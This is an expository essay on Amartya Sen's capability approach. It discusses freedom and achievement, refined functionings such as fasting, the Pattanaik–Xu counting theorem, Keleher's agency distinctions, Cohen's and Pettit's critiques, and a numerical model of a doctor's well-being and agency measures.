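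Sen added two more functions to distinguish happiness from well-being. He wrote hᵢ(bᵢ) for how happy a person's functionings bᵢ make them, and vᵢ(bᵢ) for how good a life those functionings amount to. The contented disabled man of *Equality of What?* can have a high hᵢ and a low vᵢ.

The formula treats Xᵢ and Fᵢ as fixed, but what one person can do often depends on what others choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a couple with small children in which either partner could take a demanding job, as long as the other doesn't. Each partner's capability set includes taking such a job, but at most one of them can do so.

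In these terms, achievement is one member of the set and freedom is the set itself. Achievement is much easier to observe, because most members of the set never happen. One can sometimes infer freedom from achievement. In 1984, South Africa had an income per head of $2,340 and a life expectancy of 54 years, while China had $310 and 69 years. Sen takes these lifespans as evidence of how free people were to live long, because nearly everyone who can live longer does so. But Ruth's back pain doesn't show that she lacks the freedom to relieve it, because she could have it treated.

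### Freedom as a means and as an end

In standard economics, the value of a set of options is the value of its best option. A consumer's budget set contains every bundle of goods she can afford, and economists judge the set by the bundle she picks. If all the other bundles disappeared, economists would count her as just as well off as before.

Some formal work on capabilities does the same. Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, values a person's capabilities at the highest value she can reach by using them. In his example, Aditi lives too far from an ice cream shop to walk there, and a new bus line raises the value of her capabilities by bringing the shop within reach. Parikh writes that a larger set of capabilities will have a higher value, but under his measure this is true only when the new option is better than all the old ones. A second bus line to a shop Aditi likes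 less would not raise the value of her capabilities.

On this view, freedom has only instrumental value, meaning that it is good because it leads to other good things. The opposing view is that freedom has intrinsic value, meaning that it is worth having for its own sake. Sen points out that both views have supporters on the left and the right. Milton Friedman defended free markets mainly for what they produce, and the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner defended individual freedoms for their effects on income and the use of resources. James Buchanan, another defender of markets, and Karl Marx both valued freedom for its own sake.

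Sen also separates three questions that are easy to confuse: how much freedom a person has, how much that freedom matters to her well-being, and how much it should count when we judge a society or an action. The clinic's closure reduces Ruth's freedom because it shrinks her capability set. An economist who replies that she is no worse off may be right, but he is answering the question about well-being, and his answer does not show that her freedom is unchanged.

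One reason to regret the closure is instrumental, since Ruth might change her mind in the spring or her back might suddenly get worse. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, distinguish this value of flexibility from the value of freedom of choice. A person who is unsure what she will want later, or whether her first choice will still be available, has reason to keep a second option open even if she cares only about the final result. To test for intrinsic value, we have to suppose that Ruth would certainly never have gone to the clinic.

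A freedom can also serve people who never exercise it. India has had no famine since independence in 1947, and Sen gives part of the credit to newspapers and opposition parties, which reported starvation early and made it politically damaging for a government to do nothing. A villager who never reads a newspaper benefits from this too. China had no free press during the famine of 1958–61, for which he cites death tolls of 16.5 million and 29.5 million. But he calculates that in 1981 India had 3.3 million more deaths than it would have had at China's death rate. The Indian press had done far less about chronic hunger than about famine. Someone who valued press freedom only for the lives it saves would have to weigh these figures against each other and could, in principle, decide against press freedom.

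Sen's case for the intrinsic value of freedom starts from the idea that choosing is itself an important functioning. He recalls Aristotle's view that the ability to choose is one thing that sets humans apart from other animals. If choosing is part of a good life, then a person who loses all her alternatives loses something even when she ends up doing what she would have done anyway. People who see choosing only as a way of getting things will reject the premise that it is part of a good life. Sen's best support for that premise comes from activities that a person cannot engage in unless she has alternatives.

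### Fasting and starving

Fasting requires the option to eat. The hunger striker in the first section has that option and the refugee does not, so only the hunger striker is fasting. Sen calls a functioning "refined" when its description includes the alternatives the person had, so fasting is a refined functioning and starving is an unrefined one.

In this example, the option to eat matters even though the hunger striker never takes it. If her guards stop bringing food, she will still eat nothing, but she can no longer fast in protest, because she has no food to refuse. Sen concludes that a person who has chosen to fast suffers a substantive loss when she loses the opportunity to eat.

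The case is less clear if the kitchen has closed but she still believes that a meal is waiting outside her cell. On Sen's account she is no longer fasting, because he requires that she actually be able to eat. Yet she shows the same resolve as before, and most people would admire her as much. So part of what they value in a fast is the faster's will, which depends on whether she believes there is food rather than on whether there is any.

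In the lecture, Sen introduced a general notation for refinement. Here x stands for any option, rather than a bundle of goods, and S is the menu from which a person chooses. He writes x/S for choosing x from S. If the menu shrinks to T and she still chooses x, her choice becomes x/T, which differs from x/S even though x is the same. For the hunger striker, x is eating nothing, S is a menu with proper meals, and T is a menu without them.

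### When a smaller menu changes the choice

This small change in notation creates a problem for Property alpha, also called the Chernoff condition, which is one of the most widely used conditions of rational choice. Under this condition, a person who chooses x from a menu S must also choose x from any smaller menu T that is drawn from S and still includes x. The condition seems obvious when choosing means picking the best. If the salmon is the best of ten dishes, it is still the best when the restaurant runs out of five of the others.

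Suppose that Ruth and the other campaigners hold a one-day fast outside the hospital, and that the hospital canteen is open to them.

| Menu | What the canteen offers | What Ruth does |
|---|---|---|
| S | A full dinner, thin soup, or nothing | She eats nothing |
| T | Thin soup, or nothing | She has the soup |

A woman who can choose a good dinner, thin soup or nothing eats nothing, because turning down a good dinner is a protest. When the canteen runs out of dinners, she eats the soup, because she is hungry and going without thin soup would not make her point. She violates Property alpha by choosing to eat nothing from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, where that option is still available, though most people would not think her confused.

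Sen gives a similar case about newspapers. He might choose to read *The Times* when he is free to read any paper or none. If the government banned every other paper, he might choose to read none.

An economist could defend Property alpha by describing the options more finely. On this view, going without dinner and going without soup are different acts, so Ruth has not rejected anything she chose before. Sen agrees that refining the options removes the violation, but he thinks the condition then no longer rules out any choices. The refined option x/S exists only on menu S, so no refined option appears on two menus.

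That conclusion depends on describing options as finely as Sen's notation allows, so that every change to the menu creates new options. A coarser description would distinguish only between fasting and going hungry. If the canteen ran out of one of two equally good dinners, Ruth could still fast, and an economist could reasonably expect her to do so. Property alpha would then still limit her choices among menus with at least one good dinner. This compromise requires somebody to judge which changes to a menu alter the meaning of a choice, and the list of dishes isn't enough to decide this.

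*Extended preferences and freedom of choice* studies preferences over an option together with its menu, which is close to Sen's x/S. Its main result is that such preferences, if they depend on freedom of choice, are inconsistent with the usual kind of utility function, which gives an option the same number whatever else is on the menu.

### Counting options

If freedom matters in itself, it would help to be able to say which of two menus offers more of it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, set out three plausible conditions for such a ranking:

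- Any two menus with only one option offer the same freedom, because neither leaves anything to choose.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they compare, and neither does removing an option that they share.

They proved that the only ranking that meets all three conditions is the one that counts options. Take, for example, four options, a, b, c and d. By the first condition, the menus {a} and {c} offer equal freedom. Add b to both, and by the third condition {a, b} and {b, c} offer equal freedom. Likewise, {b} and {d} offer equal freedom, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} and {c, d} do too. So {a, b} offers the same freedom as {c, d}, although the two menus have no options in common. The same steps work for menus of any size.

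We can show that a longer menu always offers more freedom by introducing a fifth option, e. By the second condition, {b, e} offers more freedom than {b}. Adding a to both menus shows that {a, b, e} offers more than {a, b}, and therefore more than {c, d}.

Sen objected that counting options ignores how good they are. A choice among three terrible options would offer as much freedom as a choice among three excellent ones. Counting also gives trivial options too much weight. By that measure, the ability to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) would add as much to a person's freedom as the ability to vote.

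Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, looked for the condition that leads to this result by weakening the others. In the weaker version, adding a second option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, and the third condition applies only to adding options, not to removing them. The ranking must still count options, up to some maximum number beyond which further options make no difference. If the maximum is one, all menus rank equally. None of these rankings depends on the quality of the options, so Foster blames the first condition, which implies that a menu with one wonderful option offers no more freedom than a menu with one dreadful option. Sen's objection about the three terrible options is the same point applied to longer menus.

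One defence of the first condition is that freedom is about having a choice, and a person with only one option has no choice, however good the option is. But this defence is based on the amount of choice and leaves out its value. Sen wants to know how far a person can lead a life she has reason to value, and by that standard one good option is worth more than one bad one. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". Their theorem is best read as a warning that we can say little about freedom without considering the quality of the options.

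### What preferences cost

The obvious remedy is to consider the person's preferences. Suppose Ruth prefers physiotherapy (x) to painkillers (y). Barberà and colleagues show that the ranking of the three possible menus then depends on what one wants to measure. If only the final result matters, {x, y} is as good as {x}, and both are better than {y}. If freedom of choice matters as well, {x, y} is better than {x}, which is better than {y}. If only freedom of choice matters, {x, y} comes first, and {x} and {y} are equal.

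The middle ranking looks closest to Sen's view, but it is hard to extend to larger menus. Suppose we add a worthless back cream (z) and compare physiotherapy alone with a choice between painkillers and the cream. The first menu's best option is better, but the second menu has more options. Foster describes three ways to handle such cases, which Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu had studied in 1993. The first ranks menus by quality and uses the number of options only to break ties, which favours physiotherapy. The second puts number first, which favours the other menu. The third ranks two menus only when quality and number agree, which leaves these two unranked. The first two always produce a ranking, but each lets the smallest difference on one scale outweigh any difference on the other.

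Using preferences to supplement a ranking by freedom, as Sen suggests, may also make the ranking inconsistent. In *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, the combined ranking is transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C) only if the person's preferences already agree with the freedom ranking wherever it applies. That is a strong restriction, because the freedom ranking then adds nothing to her preferences. Without this restriction, "strictly better" can still be transitive, but "equally good" may not be.

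The most serious problem with measuring freedom by a person's present preferences is that her freedom then depends on what she wants. By this measure, the nurse who has learned from years of bullying to want only a quiet shift would lose hardly any freedom if the hospital abolished the right to complain. Sen criticised measures of satisfaction for the same fault.

Foster's remedy is to judge menus by all the preferences the person might have when she comes to choose, instead of by just one. One menu then offers at least as much freedom as another if, under each of these preferences, its best option is at least as good as the other's. The bullied nurse's right to complain counts again, as long as she might come to want it. With a single preference, this method only compares the menus' best options. If every conceivable preference is included, one menu offers more freedom than another only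 when it contains everything on the other and something more, so most pairs of menus remain unranked. A useful measure must lie between these extremes, and someone must decide which preferences to include. Sen would include those the person could have reason to hold, which again raises the question of who judges such reasons.

### Whether freedom turns into another achievement

Refined functionings may seem to undermine the distinction between freedom and achievement. If fasting is an achievement that already includes the option of eating, then the hunger striker's freedom is part of what she achieves. A critic can argue that freedom no longer needs its own category, because a full enough list of achievements would contain all the freedom there is. He can add that Sen counts choice twice, once as one of a person's functionings and again when he values the set of options.

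Sen answers the charge of counting freedom twice by saying that one can treat choosing as a separate functioning or describe each functioning together with its alternatives, and that these are two ways of recording the same fact. He calls the contrast between them "more formal than substantive". Someone who uses the second, refined kind of description should value the capability set at the value of the refined bundle the person chose from it, and add nothing further for freedom. Suppose that going without food for a day has a value of −10 for Ruth, and that being able to eat and choosing not to has a value of 4. Her fast then has a value of −6. Adding another 4 because the canteen was open would mistakenly count her freedom to eat twice, but the method does not require this.

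The charge that the distinction collapses is partly right. When well-being achievement includes refined functionings, it already reflects some of the person's freedom, so one cannot simply add the table's two columns. But describing a refined functioning x/S still requires knowing S, the set of options from which the person chose x. To tell whether Ruth is fasting, for example, an observer has to know whether she could have eaten in the canteen, which is a fact about her freedom.

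The columns also still differ. Suppose Ruth and a colleague have the same bad back and the same offer of treatment, and the colleague accepts it. Their refined achievements differ, because the colleague has chosen treatment and Ruth has chosen to wait, but they have the same freedom to be treated. If a third nurse is also in pain but has no such offer, a health service needs to know that she differs from Ruth in what she can do. A single value for each woman's refined achievement would mix the pain, the offer and the decision.

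The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the economist Marc Fleurbaey argued against looking only at capabilities and favoured refined functionings because they combine capabilities with functionings. This combination is useful because an account that considers only what people could do would leave out how badly Ruth sleeps. Fleurbaey's proposal does not settle how far the availability of treatment makes up for an untreated back.

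### Opportunity and process

The capability set shows which lives a person could lead, but not how she came to lead one of them. Foster illustrates this with Jill, a new graduate who has become a teacher. In one version, society has removed most other occupations from her options, including civil engineering, which she would have preferred. In another, a local chieftain has pressured her to adopt his preferences. In a third, an official has made the choice for her. Even if Jill would have chosen teaching in complete freedom, most people would think that something had gone wrong in each version.

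Sen distinguishes between the opportunity aspect and the process aspect of freedom. *Human Rights and Capabilities* argues that capability helps to explain the opportunity aspect, and that both aspects can ground human rights. A court that sentences someone without a proper trial violates the process aspect of that person's freedom, whatever a fair trial would have decided. Someone who cannot get medical treatment has lost an opportunity, even if all the procedures were fair.

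Faults in the process and losses of opportunity often occur together. If the hospital ordered Ruth to attend the public hearing, she would be doing what she had planned, but under orders, which is a fault in the process. She would also lose the option of staying at home, which is a loss of opportunity. Jill's third story separates the two more clearly. The official may have had the whole list of occupations in front of him, all open to her, and picked the one she would have picked. Her opportunities, judged by the lives available, were as good as anyone's, but she did not make the choice. Sen addresses this difference with the terms "control freedom" and "effective freedom".

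A fair process can also leave people with nothing. Sen argues that terrible famines can happen even when everyone respects others' property and nobody interferes with anyone. Landless labourers starve when their wages no longer buy enough food, sometimes in years when the country has plenty. He concludes that freedom from interference is not enough. He still treats it as important in its own right, because he thinks it is especially bad for one person to violate another's freedom deliberately, even when the victim's overall opportunities stay much the same.

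None of the four measures fully records the process aspect. Suppose the hospital's board had privately decided to keep the ward open and held the public hearing only for show. Ruth would get the result she wanted, and she could speak at the hearing without risking her job, but the board would have treated her unfairly by pretending to listen.

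## Having one's goals met and bringing them about

In Sen's grid, the one-year postponement of the ward's closure counts towards Ruth's agency achievement. But suppose the hospital postponed it only because its building contractor went bankrupt, and nobody on the board looked at the campaigners' petition. The ward is still open, as Ruth wanted, but she didn't bring this about. "Agency achievement" can mean that a person's goals have come about or that she has brought them about, and the postponement is an agency achievement for Ruth only in the first sense.

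### Realized and instrumental agency success

In *Inequality Reexamined*, Sen distinguishes two kinds of agency success. Realized agency success means that a person's goal comes about, whatever part she played in it. Instrumental agency success means that it comes about partly through her own efforts. Sen's examples of such goals are the independence of one's country and the end of famine. A woman who wanted independence but spent the whole struggle abroad has realized agency success when her country becomes independent. Her sister, who organised strikes at home, has instrumental success as well.

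To illustrate the difference, Keleher supposes that she wants violence to end in country A and unrelated violence to end in country B, but takes part in the peace process only in A. If the violence ends in both, this counts as realized agency success for her in both cases, but as instrumental agency success only in A.

Every instrumental success is also a realized one, because nobody can help bring about a result that never happens. A negotiator who works for peace for ten years and fails has neither kind of success. The definition of instrumental success doesn't specify how large a person's part must be. Keleher's examples are starting a campaign and lobbying politicians, both substantial contributions. It is less clear whether one signature among nine thousand would be enough if the board would have given way without it.

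### Control freedom and effective freedom

Sen draws a related distinction between control freedom and effective freedom. A person has control freedom when she controls the outcome herself. She has effective freedom when others control it but act as she would choose, and because she would choose it. Keleher gives the example of a will. When relatives bury a man in the family plot and pay for his cousin's education because he wanted them to, his wishes determine what happens even though he can no longer act.

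*Capability and Freedom* (Pettit 2001) quotes a 1983 paper in which Sen had used similar cases. In one, a patient who is now unconscious had said that she did not want a certain treatment. Her doctors withhold it, although they think this lowers her chances of recovery. The doctors have all the control, but Sen holds that they are respecting her liberty.

One reason to count such cases as freedom is that people often don't want to control every detail themselves. Keleher can post a letter to a distant country, and would gain nothing from choosing the van that collects it or the airport it passes through. Sen points out that having to make many trivial decisions takes away the option of a peaceful life. Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, connects this with the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of proxy agency, in which people get others with more expertise or influence to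 act for them, partly to spare themselves the work and worry.

But a person who hands over control differs from one who never had it. Keleher describes a woman who lives in a comfortable house with plenty to eat and good clothes, but may not be free to decide what to wear or whom to invite for a meal, and may lose everything when her husband dies. Alkire reports a question that researchers can ask anyone who leaves a decision to somebody else: if you wished to decide, could you? The woman Keleher describes would have to answer no, while a woman who leaves the household accounts to her husband because they bore her can answer yes.

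Pettit calls the first woman's position "virtual" control. Suppose Ruth leaves the campaign's money to a treasurer and never looks at the books, but would replace him if he began spending it on things she opposed. She doesn't make the spending decisions, but they follow her wishes because she would step in if they didn't. *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen*, a later chapter by Pettit, treats the contrast between active and virtual control as independent of the one between direct and indirect control.

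Control also doesn't guarantee results. On Alkire's reading of Sen's Dewey Lectures, control means making the choices and directing the procedures, whether or not they succeed, while effective power means getting the chosen result, whoever makes the choices. Ruth can control every word of her petition and still have no effect on the hospital.

### The cake cases

In Keleher's analysis, effective freedom requires that the person's goal comes about, that the people who control the outcome act in line with what she would have chosen, and that they do so because she would have chosen it. Realized agency success requires only the first condition. Keleher distinguishes the two with cases in which Alex wants a chocolate cake and Bailey does the baking. In the table, the verdicts on realized success and effective freedom follow Keleher's account of Sen, and the verdicts on instrumental success follow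 from the definition of instrumental success.

| What happens | Realized agency success | Instrumental agency success | Effective freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey bakes the cake because Alex wants it | Yes | Only if Alex helped to bring it about, for example by asking | Yes |
| Bailey bakes it by accident, using the wrong cake mix | Yes | No | No |
| Bailey bakes it to frustrate Alex, thinking she is on a diet and will break it | Yes | No | No |
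| Bailey tries to bake it because Alex wants it, but burns it | No | No | Perhaps |

The diet case is difficult because Bailey does act on a belief about what Alex would choose. The plan works only if Alex can't resist the cake. A casino does something similar when it studies what its customers can't resist. To exclude such cases, "because she would choose it" has to mean that the helper treats her considered choice as a reason to help her get what she wants. Using her choice to predict her behavior isn't enough.

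Keleher is unsure what Sen would say about the burnt cake. She thinks that Bailey's attempt contributes to Alex's agency, and suggests that Alex may have achieved a second goal, that of having Bailey work on her behalf. A simpler answer follows from Sen's claim that effective freedom is intact as long as others "systematically" use the levers as the person would choose. A woman who burns a cake in her own oven hasn't lost the freedom to bake, and if Bailey usually succeeds, one failure doesn't deprive Alex of her effective freedom either.

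A helper can also guess wrong. If Bailey makes tiramisu because he thinks Alex would choose it, when she would have chosen the cake, she has neither realized success nor effective freedom. If she enjoys the tiramisu more than she would have enjoyed the cake, her well-being has improved but her agency has not.

The same conditions apply in politics. Suppose a member of parliament works for peace in a distant country because her constituents want it. Keleher counts this as effective freedom for them, even if she knows their wishes only from polls that most of them never answered. Their wishes must be one of her motives, but not necessarily the only one. If she wants peace only because she owns shares in an oil company there, the constituents get what they want without any effective freedom.

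### Whether a coincidence can be an achievement

Keleher thinks Sen was wrong to count every realized goal as an agency achievement. When Bailey uses the wrong mix, Alex's goal comes about through Bailey's agency, and the event does not reflect any power Alex has. Keleher ranks the notions by how much power they give a person, with control freedom first, then instrumental success, effective freedom and realized success. She would not count a realized goal as an agency achievement if the person played no part in bringing it about.

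Her view fits ordinary language, since nobody would congratulate Ruth on the contractor's bankruptcy. A government that counted every lucky event as a gain in agency would also mismeasure how much influence its citizens had gained over their lives.

Sen's treatment of forced actions also supports her view. In Keleher's example, a woman intends to vote for Candidate X, and armed supporters of X force her to do so. She votes as she intended, but Keleher, following Sen, does not count this as an agency achievement, because the supporters have violated the process aspect of the woman's freedom. So even for Sen, a person's goal can come about without this being an agency achievement.

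But people's goals are mostly about the world, and only some are about their own part in it. Suppose Ruth could choose between a stranger saving the ward for good and her own campaign saving it for a year. She would choose the stranger, because she wants women in the town to have somewhere to give birth. Yet only the campaign saving the ward would be an instrumental success. Someone who wanted to help Ruth and considered only instrumental success might not make a phone call that would save the ward, so that she could save it herself.

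Some goals include the person's own part in achieving them. A climber who wants to reach a summit on foot hasn't met her goal if a helicopter drops her there. Sen's wider notion covers such goals too, since the climber's own effort is part of what she wants to happen.

Keleher has the better case about the word "achievement", but Sen still needs to record whether a person's goals come about. Keleher allows that a lucky event may realize a person's goals and improve her well-being. But some lucky events realize a goal without improving well-being, as when the passenger in Parfit's train case hopes a stranger will recover and never hears that the stranger has recovered. Without realized agency success, the grid would omit both the passenger's hope and its fulfilment. That omission matters to someone deciding how to help, though it may not matter to someone assessing the passenger.

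### Cohen's objections

Cohen also attacked Sen's wide use of "capability" and "freedom". According to Pettit, Cohen argued in a 1993 essay that "capability" conflates what people do with what is done for them. Cohen used the word "midfare" for the effects of goods on people that precede any pleasure or satisfaction. Some of these effects are abilities, but others are simply good conditions. Milk nourishes a baby, for example, whether or not the baby can choose to drink it. Sen's argument against judging people by their goods or their satisfaction shows that midfare matters. Cohen held that Sen then slid from midfare as a whole to the part of it that involves freedom, partly because "capability" could mean either.

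Cohen thought the result was an "athletic" picture of human life, in which people live well only if they bring about their own good condition. He traced this picture to Marx's idea that people fulfil themselves through activity, and thought that it "overestimates the place of freedom and activity in well-being". When engineers maintain the pipes, people benefit from clean water that they did nothing to get.

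Sen answered that "athleticism was never intended" and that Cohen had taken the words "capability" and "achieving" too literally. Other people's choices and public policy can each add a great deal to a person's freedom to live as she would like. This deals with the charge of athleticism, but it invites the opposite complaint, that if freedom includes benefits others provide, it may become hard to distinguish from being well off.

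Freedom from malaria illustrates this problem. In *Inequality Reexamined*, Sen argued that the phrase is more than a figure of speech, because people would choose a life without malaria, and a government that eliminates the disease lets them live as they would choose. In *Amartya Sen's Unequal World*, a review of the book, Cohen (1994) objected that a woman who is free from malaria because the authorities have drained a swamp is not exercising any freedom. As Pettit reports the charge, Sen saw freedom where a preference merely happened to be satisfied.

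Sen can partly answer Cohen by appealing to effective freedom, which depends on why the authorities acted. If they drained the swamp because the residents wanted to be rid of malaria, the residents' wishes helped decide the outcome. If they drained it to build an airport and did not know about the malaria, the residents have only "realized agency success", and Cohen is right.

The residents gain another kind of freedom whatever the reason for draining the swamp. Healthy people can farm, study and travel in ways that people with recurring fevers can't, so their capability sets are larger. Cohen is right that being without malaria is a condition and not something a person does, but that condition still gives people more choices.

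### Pettit's two conditions

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends Sen against Cohen, but he also proposes a stricter test of when a person is free. He begins with a theorem Sen published in 1970, which shows that no rule for combining people's preferences into a consistent ranking can work for every set of preferences, follow every unanimous preference, and make at least two people decisive about something in their own personal sphere. "Decisive" can mean that the person makes the choice, which Pettit calls decisive choice, or that what she would have chosen determines the result, which he calls decisive preference. Pettit agrees with Sen that freedom requires only decisive preference. He argues that Cohen mistakenly thought Sen valued decisive choice.

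Decisive preference requires more than getting what one wants. To begin with, someone is free to choose between A and B only if she would get A if she preferred A and B if she preferred B. Without it, a prisoner could make himself free by learning to like his cell. Sen accepts this condition.

Pettit adds that it must not matter whose goodwill the person has. Suppose a local builder offers to cover the maternity ward's losses every January because Ruth and the other campaigners want it open. He would stop if they asked him to, so the outcome follows their preference either way. But he has signed nothing and could stop at any time, for any reason. The campaigners have realized agency success and, by Keleher's conditions, effective freedom. On Pettit's account they are still not free with respect to the ward, because the outcome follows their preference only as long as the builder is willing.

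His argument for this condition parallels the one about the prisoner. Suppose Ruth objects to the builder's plan for houses on the school playing field, and he stops paying. She could get the money back by praising the plan. If the goodwill of the powerful were enough for freedom, she could make herself free by flattering the builder. That is as hard to believe as the story of the contented prisoner.

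Pettit's own example is an oil-rich ruler who spends his income on his poor subjects, perhaps on a whim. He gives them food centres, teachers from abroad, cheap helicopter travel and treatment in the best foreign hospitals, and he doesn't mind if they turn any of it down. Pettit says that the subjects have excellent prospects of functioning well, but that they lack the capability to do so no matter how likely the ruler is to continue. In a second version, they can make the benefits more secure by fawning on him and his favourites, which Pettit expects most readers to find repellent.

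The example supports two complaints about dependence. The first is that the benefits are fragile, but this is a matter of probability, and a kind ruler or a loyal builder may be more reliable than a public budget that every new government can cut. The second is that dependence changes how people behave. Ruth may keep quiet about the playing field even if the builder has never threatened her, because she knows what she could lose. This second complaint doesn't depend on how likely he is to stop paying, and it is the better argument for Pettit's second condition. It loses some of its force if the helper wouldn't care what she said and she knows it.

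Pettit uses the second condition to explain why capabilities should matter more than good results. A critic may regard the option of going hungry as a luxury and ask why a society shouldn't guarantee that everyone is well fed, with no way to opt out. Pettit answers that an authority with the power to stop people from opting out could presumably also stop them from opting in, so people would again depend on its favour. This is less certain than he suggests, because a law can oblige children to attend school and also oblige schools to admit them, with courts to enforce both duties.

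Pettit's first condition causes trouble for some of the examples he wants to defend. Sen had said that the police serve his liberty by preventing street crime, since he does not want to be mugged. Pettit agrees, assuming that citizens generally share this preference and that the police would be forced to change if they stopped serving it. But if one citizen changed her mind, the police would act as before, so her own preference isn't decisive. The same is true of someone who lives near the drained swamp. Sen had allowed for this in the Dewey Lectures, writing that there are many liberties that people cannot exercise separately, so effective power may depend on what nearly all members of a group would choose. Pettit likewise describes such freedom as collective and very modest. Cohen's objection therefore still has some force in the individual's case, since she gets what she wants because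 most other people want it too.

### Sen's reply to Pettit

Sen (2001) replied in the same journal issue, in *Symposium on Amartya Sen's philosophy*, but didn't accept Pettit's second condition as a requirement of all freedom. In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash sets out the three cases that Sen's reply depends on, each about a disabled woman who can't leave her house without help.

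- Nobody helps her, so she stays indoors.
- Volunteers always help her out of goodwill, so she can go out whenever she wants.
- She has well-paid servants who must obey her, so she can go out whenever she wants.

Pettit's account belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree as long as someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will. On this view, the woman is free to go out only when she has servants. Sen objects that the view therefore counts the woman with volunteers as unfree, just like the woman with no help, although the first can go wherever she likes and the second can't leave the house. The capability approach distinguishes the two cases. Sen grants that dependence on goodwill matters, but treats it as one aspect of freedom among several, and he later criticised the republican view for its "single focus".

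Pettit accepts that the volunteers make a great difference. He says the ruler's subjects are much better off than before, but he describes the gain as better prospects rather than more freedom. So the disagreement is partly about a word, and Qizilbash notes that Pettit admits to having "regimented" the language of freedom. But the choice of word matters, because the woman with volunteers decides when and where she goes out, and "good prospects" would describe her just as well if the volunteers took her out on their own timetable.

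Sen's approach has the opposite weakness, since a measure of where the woman can go gives the same result whether volunteers or servants help her. Qizilbash suggests a remedy that doesn't require the republican idea of freedom, which is to count self-respect as a valuable functioning. If the woman's self-respect requires that she not depend on volunteers, she can achieve it with servants but not with volunteers, so her capability sets differ in the two cases.

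This works for a woman who minds being dependent. If she is comfortable with it, a measure of her self-respect may show no loss, while Pettit would still call her unfree. His later example is Nora, the heroine of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald lets her do almost anything she likes except eat macaroons. By the end of the play she tells him that he arranged everything to suit his own tastes, and that she came to share them or pretended to. Before that, she might have said that her self-respect was fine. Nussbaum's version of the approach can deal with her case better, because it lists the social bases of self-respect among the central capabilities. An observer can check whether a wife has legal and economic standing of her own, even if she doesn't feel the lack of it.

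## How the four measures come apart

An improvement in someone's circumstances often raises all four of Sen's measures. If the hospital gave Ruth a pay rise, she could afford both physiotherapy and campaign leaflets, and would probably buy some of each. But Sen gives several cases in which the measures don't move together, so it matters which one a helper looks at.

### The doctor, Gandhi and the bystander

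In *Inequality Reexamined*, Sen imagines a doctor who would give up some of her well-being to work in a very poor country, but who lacks the means to go. She then gets the means and goes. Her agency freedom and agency achievement have grown, since this is the work she most wants to do. Her well-being freedom is at least as great as before, because she could still have stayed at home, but her well-being achievement has fallen, because her life is now harder.

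In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen gives the example of Mohandas Gandhi, whom the authorities in British India had confined to his home and barred from political activity. His release expanded his agency freedom, and presumably his well-being freedom too, since he could now choose to live quietly and comfortably. But his well-being declined because of the hardships he accepted in campaigning for independence.

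In another of Sen's cases, a bystander becomes able to save someone, but doing so would make him worse off. Suppose he is walking beside a cold river when he sees a swimmer in trouble. If he had taken another street, he would have had a pleasant evening and known nothing about it. His agency freedom is now greater, because he can save a life, which he has good reason to want to do. But his well-being freedom has fallen, because he must either risk the cold water or live with having let someone drown, and both are worse for him than the evening he would otherwise have had.

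Sen finds "no mystery" in such results. If a person has goals other than her own well-being, greater power to pursue them can reduce her well-being achievement and even her well-being freedom. He expects people who equate advantage with self-interest to have trouble seeing what the doctor has gained. He claims only that more agency freedom is an advantage from the point of view of agency, and accepts that it need not be one from the point of view of well-being.

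### The doctor in numbers

A small illustrative model, which is not Sen's own, shows how the measures can differ. Each option has two scores out of ten. The well-being score, w, measures how well the doctor's own life would go. The goal score, g, measures how far the option would realize her considered goals, which include her own well-being to the extent she gives it weight. She always picks the option with the highest g.

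| Option | w | g |
|---|---|---|
| Practise at home | 8 | 4 |
| Retire | 9 | 2 |
| Work abroad, once she has funding | 4 | 9 |

Her achievements are the w and g of the option she picks. Her freedoms are the highest w and the highest g available to her, even if they belong to different options. Standard economics values a consumer's budget set in the same way, by its best member.

| Measure | Before funding | After funding |
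|---|---|---|
| Well-being achievement | 8 | 4 |
| Well-being freedom | 9 | 9 |
| Agency achievement | 4 | 9 |
| Agency freedom | 4 | 9 |

Before the funding arrives, she practises at home because 4 is higher than 2, although retiring would give her slightly more well-being. Once she can work abroad, she goes, and her well-being achievement falls from 8 to 4. Her well-being freedom stays at 9 because she could still retire.

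Only the order of the scores within each column matters here, so any other numbers in the same order would move the measures in the same directions. Subtracting the 4 points of w she loses from the 5 points of g she gains would not show that she is 1 point better off, because the two scales measure different things.

Other changes to her options affect the measures differently. If her pension fund collapses and she can't afford to retire, her well-being freedom falls from 9 to 8, and the other three measures stay the same. If the funding is cash, she could instead spend it on a more comfortable retirement with a w of 10. Her well-being freedom then rises to 10, but her well-being achievement still falls to 4.

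Agency achievement and agency freedom never differ in the model, because the doctor always picks the highest g and gets the result she expects. Real people sometimes choose badly or have bad luck, and then achieve less than they could have.

### A relative blocks the trip

Suppose the doctor's brother is afraid for her and persuades the funder to withdraw the money just before she leaves. Her only options are again to practise at home or retire, so she practises at home. Her well-being achievement is 8 instead of the 4 it would have been abroad, and her well-being freedom is still 9. Both agency measures fall from 9 to 4.

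The brother can truthfully claim that his sister is better off than she would have been and has lost no opportunity to live well. Anyone who judged only by well-being would have to agree that he had improved her life without taking anything from her, because her loss appears only in the agency measures.

She may be miserable about it, but she would be worse off than she would have been abroad only if frustration lowered her w at home from 8 to below 4. Her stronger complaint is that her brother has stopped her from doing what she had decided to do, and she could make that complaint even if she soon cheered up.

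All four measures are now the same as they were before the funding, although then she only lacked money and now someone has deliberately stopped her. We can't tell from the measures whether he was justified.

### The army sends her

Now suppose the army conscripts the doctor and sends her to the clinic abroad where she would have volunteered, so that work abroad is her only option. Her well-being achievement is 4 and both agency measures are 9, just as if she had volunteered. Her well-being freedom falls from 9 to 4, since she can no longer practise at home or retire. By these figures, conscription leaves her no worse off as an agent, which is hard to believe.

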